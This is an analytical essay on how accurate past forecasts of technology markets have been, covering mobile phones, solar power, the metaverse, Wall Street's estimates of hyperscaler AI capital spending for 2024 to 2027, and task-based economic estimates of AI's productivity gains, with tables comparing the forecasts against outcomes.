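The 56 percent is an average for the whole period, so growth in any one pair of years may have differed somewhat. But subscriptions can't have doubled four times in a row. More than 700 million people, about 12 percent of the world's population, had one in 2000. Four doublings would have brought the total to over 11 billion by 2010, more than the number of people in the world. The book is unclear about whether Khosla was counting subscriptions, phones sold or something else, and other measures may have grown faster. On the ITU's figures, the experts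 made a serious error in the same direction four times, but it was not tenfold, because they predicted a little over half of the growth that occurred.

Individual forecasts from the period support the smaller estimate. In 2006 IDC forecast 2.1 billion wireless subscribers in 2008 and 2.3 billion in 2010, according to a chart reproduced in the US Department of Justice's *Delivering Personal Broadband And The Mobile Internet*. Those figures are 53 and 44 percent of the ITU's totals for those years. In July 2005 Gartner forecast that 2.6 billion phones would be in use by 2009, according to InternetNews' *Cell Phones Rising* (2005). Benton's *4.6 billion mobile subscriptions by the end of 2009* (2009) reports that the ITU expected 4.6 billion subscriptions by the end of 2009.

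Differences in definition probably explain part of each gap, but not a factor of two. ITU News' *A snapshot of the ICT market* (2008) warns that there are fewer phones and users than subscriptions, because some people have several subscriptions and operators count inactive prepaid accounts in different ways.

Gartner also raised its forecast of 2005 phone sales twice, from 720 million to 750 million in May and then to 779 million in July. Anchoring on its own earlier figures would produce repeated revisions in the same direction, but two revisions are too few to prove it.

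Firms sometimes made very different forecasts about the same technology. In 2004 the research firm EMC expected the world to pass 2 billion mobile subscribers by mid-2006, while the Yankee Group expected this by 2010, according to Techdirt's *How Quickly Will Mobile Subscriptions Grow?* (2004). Working backward from the ITU's figures, subscriptions passed 2 billion around the end of 2005, so EMC was about right and the Yankee Group's date was more than four years too late. Averaging the two forecasts would have hidden the firms' disagreement about how quickly people in China and India would buy phones, which was the question worth investigating.

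McKinsey made a much larger error in the first years of the mobile phone industry. According to Hochheiser, a historian at the engineering association IEEE, it told AT&T in 1983 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile subscribers by 2000. The industry reached that number in 1987 and had 109 million subscribers in 2000, about 120 times the forecast. *The Innovator's Ecosystem* (Khosla, 2011) dates the same study to 1986. If that is right, the error would be much harder to excuse, because the industry reached the number forecast for 2000 the following year, whereas in 1983 most Americans had not yet seen a mobile phone.

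### What academic scoring has found

Academic studies of technology forecasts avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose a set of predictions before judging them. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel to score 100 innovations from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who thought them very likely by the end of the century.

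Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each prediction on a five-point scale. The top rating was for a remarkable prediction that had come true, and the bottom rating was for one that made the experts wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was in the top two categories, which required the innovation to have arrived. Predictions that might still come true counted as misses.

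The panel judged about 45 percent of the predictions correct. It rated the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes among the best predictions, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the worst. About 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about 50 percent. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends, already visible in 1967, toward cheaper and more capable electronics. The nine fields averaged about 11 predictions each, so the 80 percent figure may rest on a small number of predictions.

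Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so we cannot tell whether 45 percent was better or worse than a well-informed person would have managed. Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to judge. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the predictions. They also gave a separate list of less likely innovations, with odds of up to five to one in favor, or 83 percent, and the main list was supposed to be more likely than that. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he acknowledges that the book is ambiguous about how far they meant to predict anything.

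In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins scored a broader collection of technology forecasts. Of the nine characteristics they tested, only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect a development too early as too late, which counts against any general rule that technology forecasts are too optimistic or too cautious.

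In 2018, Kott and Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and judged their overall accuracy to be quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than forecasts about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons. This matches Albright's result for computers and communication. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others.

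None of these studies directly tests consultancies or agencies. They mostly score forecasts of whether and when a technology would appear, while a consultancy usually forecasts how much people will spend on it. Kahn and Wiener could be right that businesses would use computers everywhere and still have no idea how many computers those businesses would buy.

### The metaverse and solar power

Two more recent cases show how far estimates of a technology's size can be too high or too low. In 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta and announced that it would build the metaverse, a loose term for shared virtual worlds. Within a year, Citi estimated that the metaverse could be an $8 trillion to $13 trillion market by 2030, and McKinsey estimated that it could generate up to $5 trillion by then. Gartner predicted that a quarter of all people would spend at least an hour a day in it by 2026.

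The business has remained small by comparison. Meta's division for virtual-reality headsets and related products took in about $2 billion a year from 2022 to 2025, while its annual operating loss grew from about $14 billion to about $19 billion. A quarter of the world's population is roughly two billion people, but Roblox, one of the most popular virtual worlds, had about 150 million daily users in late 2025.

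The metaverse forecasts for 2030 have not formally failed, and they may never do so because their definitions are so broad. Online shopping made up $2 trillion or more of McKinsey's estimate, and a generous analyst could count a lot of ordinary e-commerce in 2030 as part of the metaverse. Citi and McKinsey published within a few months of each other, during the same wave of publicity, so it was only weak evidence of the market's eventual size that both forecast a market in the trillions.

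The International Energy Agency (IEA) made the opposite error about solar power. The world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2009, and the main scenario in that year's *World Energy Outlook* projected 244 gigawatts in 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The projection implied growth of about 12 percent a year, but capacity grew by about 40 percent a year from 2009 to 2016. In the 2010 edition, the IEA projected 180 gigawatts by 2024, a level the world reached in early 2015.

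Later editions started from higher totals, but for most of the following decade the IEA still projected that yearly additions would stay near their current level or fall. Actual additions rose from less than 20 gigawatts in 2010 to about 100 gigawatts in 2019. Updating the starting point each time but not the assumption about growth is what we would expect from an institution that anchors on recent values.

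The IEA replies that these are scenarios, not forecasts. For many years its main scenario showed what would happen under policies that governments had already adopted or announced, and governments kept adding new ones. This is a fair answer to someone who treats the scenario as the agency's best guess, but it is a weaker explanation of the whole gap, because solar panels also became cheaper much faster than the agency assumed. The IEA does publish forecasts in its yearly reports on renewable energy, and those have been too low as well. In December 2022 it raised its five-year forecast of growth in renewable capacity by about 30 percent from the previous year's.

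### Expert judgment against simple trends

A simple extrapolation might have done better for solar power. In a 2021 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Meng, Way, Verdolini and Diaz Anadon compared two kinds of cost forecasts for six energy technologies: those that researchers had collected from experts and those from simple statistical models. They checked both against costs in 2019.

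The models were of two basic types. One assumes that cost falls by a steady percentage each year, as in Moore's law for computer chips. The other, known as Wright's law, assumes that cost falls by a steady percentage each time total production to date doubles:

new cost = old cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

If cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of production, roughly the historical rate for solar panels, two doublings would cut the cost from 100 to 64, and five would cut it to 33. A forecaster who expects too little production will therefore expect too small a fall in cost, which makes low production seem more plausible.

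The models did better than the experts. Both methods gave ranges meant to contain the true cost 90 percent of the time, and the models' ranges were much more likely to contain it. The models' middle estimates were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost every case. An extrapolation from past data can't account for a government's future decision to subsidize solar panels on a large scale, and most of the experts apparently couldn't foresee such a decision either.

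The result may not apply to technologies without a long record, because Wright's law requires years of cost and production data. Nobody had such data for the metaverse in 2022 or mobile phones in 1983.

### How large the errors are and which way they run

An error of a factor of two seems ordinary for forecasts of fast-changing markets made four to ten years ahead. IDC's forecast of mobile subscribers for 2010 was too low by slightly more than a factor of two, and its forecast for semiconductors was too high by about the same factor. Errors were smaller in established businesses such as bank payments, and far larger for mobile phones in 1983, when there was almost no market to measure. People chose to write about these cases after the outcomes were known, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

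How far a technology has already spread may be a better guide to whether forecasts will be too high or too low than the type of institution making them. Forecasters underestimated phones in the 2000s and solar panels in the 2010s, when people were already buying large numbers of them and prices were falling. They overestimated connected devices and the metaverse, when most of the expected buyers did not yet exist. Personal computers don't fit either group, since IDC overestimated sales of a mature product that was about to decline. The type of institution is a poor guide, since McKinsey greatly underestimated mobile phones and apparently overestimated the Internet of Things.

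Whether a forecast looks too cautious or too optimistic can also depend on what it measures. Mallinson, in *Long-term forecasting for mobile broadband with HSPA and LTE*, argues from experience in the telecommunications industry that forecasters tend to underestimate volumes and overestimate prices. Suppose they expect one billion users to pay $50 each, but two billion users pay $20 each. The forecast of users is half the true number, while the forecast of revenue is 25 percent too high, at $50 billion instead of $40 billion.

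Spending forecasts may also be biased upward by their sources. In *IT market forecasting is dangerously broken*, Chapple blames research firms for relying on buyers' stated spending plans and optimistic hints from vendors. Chapple, a consultant who works with the industry, gives little data for this claim. If it is true, firms that survey the same buyers share an error that averaging their forecasts can't remove.

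Publishing a range gives limited protection against error. The top of McKinsey's 2015 range for the Internet of Things in 2020 was more than three times the bottom, and the firm's later estimates do not rule out an outcome below the range.

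## How well did Wall Street forecast spending on AI?

Readers can score forecasts of AI spending much sooner than most of the forecasts in the previous section, because the biggest spenders report their capital expenditure (capex) every quarter. Sell-side analysts forecast capex for each hyperscaler, and data firms such as FactSet combine their estimates into a consensus for the group, usually Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Some of this capex has little to do with AI. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026.

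### Too low in 2024 and 2025

According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), analysts' consensus forecasts at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied that hyperscalers' capital spending would grow by about 20 percent that year, but it grew by more than 50 percent both times. Spending therefore exceeded the forecast by roughly 25 percent or more each year.

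The errors are larger when calculated from the yearly totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Capex grew by 56 percent from $154 billion in 2023 to $241 billion in 2024, then by 73 percent to $416 billion in 2025. The table compares the consensus with a simple rule that assumes spending will grow as fast as it did the year before. For 2026, the table uses the August consensus in place of actual spending.

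| Year | Consensus at start of year, $ billions | Simple rule, $ billions | Outcome, $ billions | Outcome above consensus | Outcome above simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 185 | 149 | 241 | 30% | 62% |
| 2025 | About 289 | 377 | 416 | 44% | 10% |
| 2026 | 540 | 718 | About 794 | 47% | 11% |

The forecast for 2024 was reasonable when analysts made it. Capex had grown by an average of 17 percent a year since 2020 and had fallen slightly in 2023, so the simple rule would have done much worse. The forecast for 2025 is harder to defend, because analysts again expected growth of about 20 percent just after capex had grown 56 percent. But three years from a single boom are too few to show that the simple rule is better, and the rule will fail badly in the year the boom ends.

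### How the forecast for 2026 rose

At the beginning of 2025, analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend about $314 billion in 2026, which was about a quarter less than the companies actually spent in 2025. The $314 billion figure is derived from Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, in which the later consensus of $518 billion is 65 percent higher than the early forecast.

| Date of consensus | Forecast for 2026, $ billions |
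|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About 314 |
| October 2025, before third-quarter results | 465 |
| December 2025 | 527 |
| January 2026, before fourth-quarter results | 540 |
| Late February 2026 | 667 |
| June 2026 | About 754 |
| August 2026 | 794 |

Cingari's *AI Overdrive* (2026) gives the two figures for early 2026, and Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives the last. The June figure is calculated from a Goldman note, quoted in the Danish newsletter Økonomisk Ugebrev, that gave a 2027 consensus of $920 billion and growth of 22 percent.

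These figures probably cover the same companies. The Barron's article *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) names the usual five for its August total of $799 billion, but several of the earlier reports don't list them. The reported growth rates imply similar totals for 2025, at about $402 billion from Barton's figures, $412 billion from Cingari's and $410 billion from the June note's. If a large company had joined the group between reports, the 2025 total should have jumped too.

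Other published figures don't belong in the series. *A $400 billion bonanza* (Nguyen and Bary, 2025) reports an August 2025 consensus of $402 billion for 2026, but that figure leaves out Oracle. Comparing it with October's $465 billion, which includes Oracle, would make the addition of a company look like a raised forecast. LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (2026) gives a consensus of just over $600 billion on February 10, but it uses Bloomberg's median estimates for fiscal years, and Microsoft's fiscal 2026 ended in June.

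Estimates also depend on what counts as capital spending. FactSet's July estimate of nearly $800 billion includes customer prepayments and finance leases (long rentals that companies record much like purchases), according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). Goldman Sachs put the hyperscalers' capex in the third quarter of 2025 at $106 billion, while Fitzgerald's figures imply about $114 billion for just four of them. Fitzgerald counts finance leases, but Goldman may not have.

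### The latest results and the forecasts for 2027

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier by Fitzgerald's calculation. Their total for the first nine months was over $515 billion. To meet their own forecasts for the year, they would have to spend roughly $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter.

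Analysts had expected two of them, Alphabet and Microsoft, to spend even more. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion against a forecast of $55.8 billion, and Microsoft spent $39.4 billion in cash against $45.9 billion, according to a Chinese news report, 罗 (2026), *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%*. The gaps may be mostly due to timing. Alphabet didn't change its forecast for the year, and Microsoft cut its own by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering data-center capacity.

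Estimates for 2027 have risen even faster than those for 2026 did. Barron's compared the August consensus for fiscal 2027 with analysts' first estimates and found an average increase of 183 percent across the five companies, from 78 percent for Microsoft to 266 percent for Alphabet. The average increase over the previous decade was 33 percent, so analysts' first estimates for these companies were usually too low even before the boom.

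By September, the consensus forecast for 2027 was $1.1 trillion and Goldman's was $1.2 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026). The research firm TrendForce forecast more than $1.5 trillion, but its total covers nine companies, including four Chinese ones, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

In November, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) said that Wall Street was trimming its forecasts. The evidence was a remark on CNBC by Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower, who said that spending on data centers by 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion instead of $7 trillion. This was one investor's guess, and it doesn't show that the consensus forecast for 2027 had fallen.

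### Four possible explanations

Analysts might have herded, anchored on what the companies said they would spend, assumed that fast growth fades, or been surprised by news that nobody could have foreseen. The forecasts should look different in each case.

| Explanation | Spread of estimates | Timing of revisions | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | Narrower than analysts' own evidence justifies | After other analysts revise | Either way, but slow to correct |
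| Anchoring on company guidance | Narrow once guidance is out, wider before | Just after companies announce plans | The same as the errors in the guidance |
| Assuming that growth fades | Narrow if analysts use similar models | Whenever new results raise the starting point | Too low until growth really does slow |
| Unforeseeable news | As wide as honest disagreement | When the news arrives | Too high about as often as too low |

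A proper test for herding would need individual analysts' estimates and many separate outcomes, which the published totals don't provide. The consensus rose by only $13 billion between mid-December and the start of the next earnings season, then by $127 billion during that season, when every analyst was hearing the same company news. This timing suggests that analysts were not copying one another's upgrades in a long chain. Some may still have kept their higher estimates to themselves, although dissent was possible, as when the brokerage Roth publicly called the 2026 consensus conservative in August 2025.

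Herding also can't explain why the group started too low. Copying keeps forecasts together, wherever they happen to be.

The evidence for reliance on guidance, the companies' own published spending forecasts, is stronger. By Fitzgerald's figures, early-2026 guidance from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft totaled about $645 billion, including an estimate for Microsoft. Oracle seems to have been spending about $50 billion a year, judging by the gap between Barron's total for five companies and Fitzgerald's for four. Adding Oracle brings the total to about $695 billion, compared with a consensus of $667 billion in late February. By August the total had risen to about $782 billion and the consensus to $794 billion.

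Analysts can reasonably follow a company's guidance, since the company knows its own plans better than they do. They also have an incentive to stay close to it, because brokerages want company managers to keep talking to them. Following guidance becomes anchoring if the guidance is predictably too low and analysts don't allow for that. All four companies' figures rose between January and July. But in October the combined guidance fell slightly, to between $720 billion and $740 billion, so an analyst who had added a margin in August for another increase would probably have made a worse forecast.

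Company guidance can't explain the forecasts of 20 percent growth, because analysts made them before the companies had announced their plans for the year. The best explanation for these early forecasts is that analysts assumed growth would fade. In December 2025, they expected growth to fall from 75 percent to 25 percent by the end of 2026. In June 2026, they expected it to fall from 84 percent in 2026 to 22 percent in 2027. Spending had doubled twice since 2023, but analysts kept forecasting growth of 20 to 25 percent for the following year. The International Energy Agency made the same mistake in its solar projections.

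Analysts also expect spending to level off in later years. In Vanguard's figures, the consensus rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Growth will eventually slow, since no company can double its spending forever, but analysts predicted the slowdown too early.

Some of the error did come from news that nobody had. Between January and August the 2026 consensus rose by $254 billion. Half of the increase came during the first earnings season, when the companies announced plans they had presumably been working on for months. The other half came later, as they raised their plans again, and an analyst could hardly have known in January about plans Amazon had not yet made. Investors seem to have been surprised too. Barron's notes that Alphabet's shares fell 7 percent the day after it raised its guidance in July, though the company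 published other results at the same time.

News alone probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. The 2026 consensus rose at all six steps in the table above, and if rises and falls were equally likely, six moves in the same direction would happen only about 3 percent of the time. The three yearly errors in the same direction are weak evidence, because that would happen by chance one time in four.

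Analysts could reply that an honest forecast should allow for a crash, so it will look too low in every year without one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that spending will be 50 instead of 100. The probability-weighted forecast would be 95, and spending would exceed it by about 5 percent if no crash came. The actual gaps were 30 to 47 percent, so analysts would have needed to think a crash was far more likely than 10 percent.

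The most plausible explanation is that analysts assumed growth would fade until the companies told them otherwise, and then mostly adopted the companies' numbers. They could have done both without looking at one another's forecasts. Even so, dozens of estimates for a given year would have contained little more than one shared assumption and five companies' announcements.

### Goldman as scorekeeper and contestant

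Much of the evidence that the consensus was too low comes from Goldman Sachs, which publishes a rival forecast and benefits when clients see that other forecasts have been wrong. Vanguard's totals and a separate analysis by Barron's support Goldman on the past errors, so the conflict of interest matters more for its claims about the future.

Goldman forecast 2026 spending better than the consensus it criticized, but by less than its criticism might suggest. In December 2025 it wrote that, judging by earlier investment booms, spending could exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion and reach about $727 billion. In February, when the consensus was $667 billion, its higher scenarios reached $700 billion to $725 billion. Spending now seems likely to exceed both estimates. Goldman's forecast for 2027 is only about 9 percent above the consensus and, like the consensus, assumes that growth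 will slow, from nearly 100 percent in 2026 to 54 percent in 2027 and 12 percent in 2028.

Goldman Sachs publishes several other totals. One, reported by investingLive (2026), is more than $5 trillion for four companies through the end of the decade. Another, from the bank itself, is about $7.6 trillion for computing, data centers and power between 2026 and 2031. The totals cover different things, but they come from the same bank, so they are not separate opinions even when they appear in separate news stories.

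### Spending is not the same as returns

Analysts could be right that companies will spend $1 trillion even if the companies never earn it back. In October 2026 Gartner estimated that the owners of AI data centers would have to take in $8.5 trillion by the end of 2030 to pay for the investments they have announced, the cost of financing them and the returns investors expect. It forecast that they would receive at most $3.6 trillion, or 42 percent of that. Bain, a consultancy, had recently estimated that yearly spending on AI infrastructure could reach $1.5 trillion by 2031 and that the market for AI services would have to exceed $6 trillion a year to pay for it. Cooter (2026) describes both estimates in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*.

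Both firms would normally have an incentive to be optimistic, which makes their warnings a little more credible. The warnings are not fully independent, though, because each starts from expected spending. Gartner's $3.6 trillion is itself a forecast, and forecasters have also made large errors about AI companies' revenue.

In September, Goldman's strategists calculated that the five hyperscalers would need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue over the next few years to break even. Bain's figure is twenty times as large, but it covers the whole industry in a later year. In January, Goldman estimated that keeping returns as high as investors were used to would take more than $1 trillion a year in profit, compared with the $450 billion that analysts expected for 2026 (reported in Fortune, 2026).

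That calculation used the consensus forecast of the time, which was for capex to average $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. The later figures raise the average to about $770 billion. If the required profit rises in proportion, it is now over $1.5 trillion a year, so analysts who underestimated spending also made the investment look easier to recover.

The spending has already reduced the companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capex. Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest spenders had $62 billion of it over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. They can borrow to keep building for a while, but if the revenue doesn't come they will probably cut back. Any forecast of capex for 2030 therefore depends on how much customers will be paying for AI by then.

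## Do forecasts of AI's economic effects rest on the same few numbers?

How much customers will pay for AI depends partly on how much more productive it makes them. Several of the best-known estimates of that gain use the same formula, the same scores for which tasks AI can do, and the same few early workplace experiments. Their results still differ about tenfold because economists interpret the shared inputs differently and those differences multiply.

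### The task-based calculation

Many of these estimates are of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Labor productivity, which is output per hour worked, usually rises by more than TFP because companies invest more when production becomes cheaper.

The economist Daron Acemoglu set out the most widely used method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The idea is that if a task accounts for 1 percent of the economy's costs and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1 percent more with the same resources. Adding up all the tasks gives the formula that Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, also uses:

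TFP gain = share of the economy exposed to AI × share of exposed tasks worth automating × labor cost saved × labor's share of the cost

Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of the economy and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of that within ten years. AI would save 27 percent of the labor cost of those tasks. Labor makes up a little over half of their total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4 percent:

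0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

TFP would therefore be about 0.7 percent higher after ten years, which adds less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives 0.71 percent, the formula's result if labor's share of the cost is 57 percent. Acemoglu argued that even these figures could be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. GDP would rise by about 1 percent over the decade if extra investment is included, according to MIT Sloan.

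### Where the inputs come from

The 20 percent comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2024 *Science* paper by Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves. One of their measures sorts tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do: none, up to 50 percent, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all.

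Using the same ratings, Arnon estimated for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that 40 percent of the economy was exposed. Eloundou and colleagues had also scored the five groups of tasks 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half of a task, and so left out the group with that score, although AI could do 50 to 90 percent of each task in it. Arnon included that group, which accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates.

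Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated the 23 percent figure for computer vision, software that interprets images, by comparing the cost of building such systems with the wages they would save. Acemoglu and Arnon both applied it to generative AI, which has very different costs. A company that wants software to inspect its products may have to pay for a custom system, while a company that wants help with writing can buy a subscription.

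The estimates of savings come from experiments with early tools. Acemoglu averaged the results of two. In one, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-service agents with an AI assistant completed 14 percent more work, and in the other, Noy and Zhang found that people using ChatGPT did writing tasks 40 percent faster. Arnon lists seven studies, including those two, and assumes a saving of about 25 percent that grows to 40 percent over the coming decades. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) at the OECD adapted Acemoglu's method to individual industries in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They averaged the three most precise results available and got 30 percent.

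### The main estimates side by side

Two recent calculations build on other people's numbers. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's exposure figure but estimates the savings from new experiments. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, add hypothetical boosts to the projections of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress. The Goldman Sachs figure in the table comes from the bank's 2023 report *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, and the McKinsey figure comes from the consultancy's 2023 report *The economic potential of generative AI*.

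| Estimate | Result and horizon | Source of exposure scores | Source of savings | Earlier work it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US labor productivity: +1.5 points a year for ten years after wide adoption | Its own scoring of O*NET tasks | Studies of companies that adopted AI early | No earlier generative AI estimate |
| McKinsey, 2023 | Labor productivity: +0.1 to 0.6 points a year to 2040 | Its own scoring of work activities | Its own estimate of hours saved | Its own 2017 automation model |
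| IMF, 2024 | Almost 40% of jobs worldwide affected, with no date | An index of how far AI's abilities overlap with each job's | None | Academic exposure research |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | US TFP: +0.7% in total over ten years | Eloundou and colleagues | Two experiments | Svanberg and colleagues' 23% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, OECD, 2025 | US and UK labor productivity: +0.4 to 1.3 points a year for ten years | Eloundou and colleagues | Three experiments | Acemoglu's method |
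| Arnon, Penn Wharton, 2025 | US TFP and GDP: +1.5% in total by 2035 | Eloundou and colleagues | Seven experiments | Acemoglu's method and the same 23% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 2025 | Productivity: about +20% in total over ten years | Eloundou and colleagues | Its own experiments | Acemoglu's method and exposure figure |
| CBO, 2026 | US business TFP: +0.1 points a year for ten years | Not given in its forecast summaries | Not given in its forecast summaries | None named in those summaries |
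| Dynan and colleagues, 2026 | US business TFP: +0.5 or +1 point a year for 30 years, as scenarios | None | None | CBO's projections |

Four of the nine use Eloundou and colleagues' ratings and Acemoglu's method. Misch and colleagues also used the method in a 2025 IMF working paper, which found a gain of about 1 percent over five years for Europe. Goldman Sachs and McKinsey scored tasks themselves in 2023, before Acemoglu's paper, so their estimates are more independent of the rest. But they too started from descriptions of what workers do now, and both firms have the commercial reasons for optimism described earlier.

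The OECD figures are easy to count more than once because largely the same people published four ranges, including the labor productivity range in the table. *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) put the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year, and a later version raised that to 0.3 to 0.9, according to an abstract quoted by himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) reviewed OECD work and related studies and gave 0.3 to 0.7.

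CBO's figure covers only nonfarm businesses, which make up about 75 percent of the economy, so it is equivalent to about 0.075 points for the whole economy. That is very close to Acemoglu's 0.07, but the match proves little because two small rounded numbers can easily match by chance. CBO does have regular contact with other forecasters. CBO (2025) scheduled a session on forecasting TFP growth for its outside advisers that autumn, with a Morgan Stanley economist on the program to discuss its preliminary forecast. Such meetings may catch mistakes, but they also make the forecasts less independent.

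### Why shared inputs still give a tenfold spread

The next table starts from Acemoglu's inputs and changes one at a time, using values that other economists have chosen.

| Change | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| 40% of the economy exposed instead of 20%, as Arnon assumes | 1.3% |
| Companies use AI for 60% of exposed tasks instead of 23%, close to the OECD's fastest US scenario | 1.7% |
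| Companies use AI for all exposed tasks | 2.9% |
| AI saves 40% of labor cost instead of 27%, as Arnon expects eventually | 1.0% |
| AI saves 27% of all costs, not only labor | 1.2% |

Together, doubling the exposure, raising adoption to 60 percent and applying the saving to all costs give 6.5 percent, almost ten times Acemoglu's result, though none of these changes produces a tenfold difference alone. Filippucci and colleagues apply the saving to all costs, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a computer and office space.

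The top of the OECD's 2024 range for TFP is about 0.6 points a year, or 6.5 percent over ten years. A newspaper reader could easily mistake the annual figure for Acemoglu's 0.7 percent, which is the total for the decade. The OECD's labor productivity figures are about one and a half times its TFP figures, so comparing them with Acemoglu's TFP estimate widens the gap further.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* shows how much the result can change. It multiplies 19.9 percent exposure by a productivity effect of 175.1 percent and a labor share of 57 percent to get about 20 percent. Omitting the 23 percent assumes that companies will use AI for every exposed task. The calculation also seems to use the 175.1 percent productivity gain where it needs the percentage reduction in labor cost, which can't exceed 100 percent. If workers produce 2.75 times as much in an hour, the labor cost of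 a task falls by about 64 percent. Using 64 percent lowers the result to about 7 percent, and restoring the 23 percent lowers it to 1.7 percent.

*The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one from Anthropic based on how people use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic's estimate is about 16 times as high, even though in both, the tasks AI can reach account for 18 to 20 percent of wages. Adhikari attributes the gap to speed, because AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast in experiments and 9 to 12 times as fast in the usage data. But speed can explain only part of the gap in Acemoglu's formula. A task done ten times as fast needs 90 percent less labor, which is 3.3 times the saving Acemoglu uses. Assuming that companies will use AI for every exposed task multiplies the result by another 4.3, and these two changes together account for most of the gap. The usage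 data may also overstate typical savings, since people tend to use AI for the tasks it speeds up most.

An error in the exposure ratings would affect every estimate that uses them, so even a tenfold spread between estimates may not cover the likely range. The ratings are now more likely to be too low than too high, because AI models have become far more capable than those the raters judged in 2023.

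### What the calculation leaves out

Arnon's model omits changes in product quality, new products and tasks, and any effect of AI on innovation. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper leaves out the most important channels while claiming to cover AI's effects on the whole economy. The omitted effects matter less for a ten-year estimate if companies adopt AI slowly, but over a longer period they could outweigh the effects the models include.

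The formula gives a one-time increase in the level of output. In Arnon's projection, AI adds 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth at its peak in 2032, but less than 0.04 points once companies have finished adopting it. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of technology to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until most people had one. They contrast it with inventions that keep growth higher for longer, such as the microscope, which helped scientists make further discoveries. They call AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question.

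If AI could do both production and research, better AI would lead to more discoveries, including ways to improve AI further. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 study by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, reviews models in which this feedback makes growth accelerate. In one model, by Korinek, productivity growth could exceed 18 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labor.

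The main counterargument is that the slowest step limits the whole process. If a research project spends half its time on analysis and half on experiments, and AI makes only the analysis instant, the project is just twice as fast. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate both production and research, but slowly improving tasks hold back growth. The models therefore differ mostly in how easily they assume fast tasks can substitute for slow ones, and experiments on writing and customer service can't measure that.

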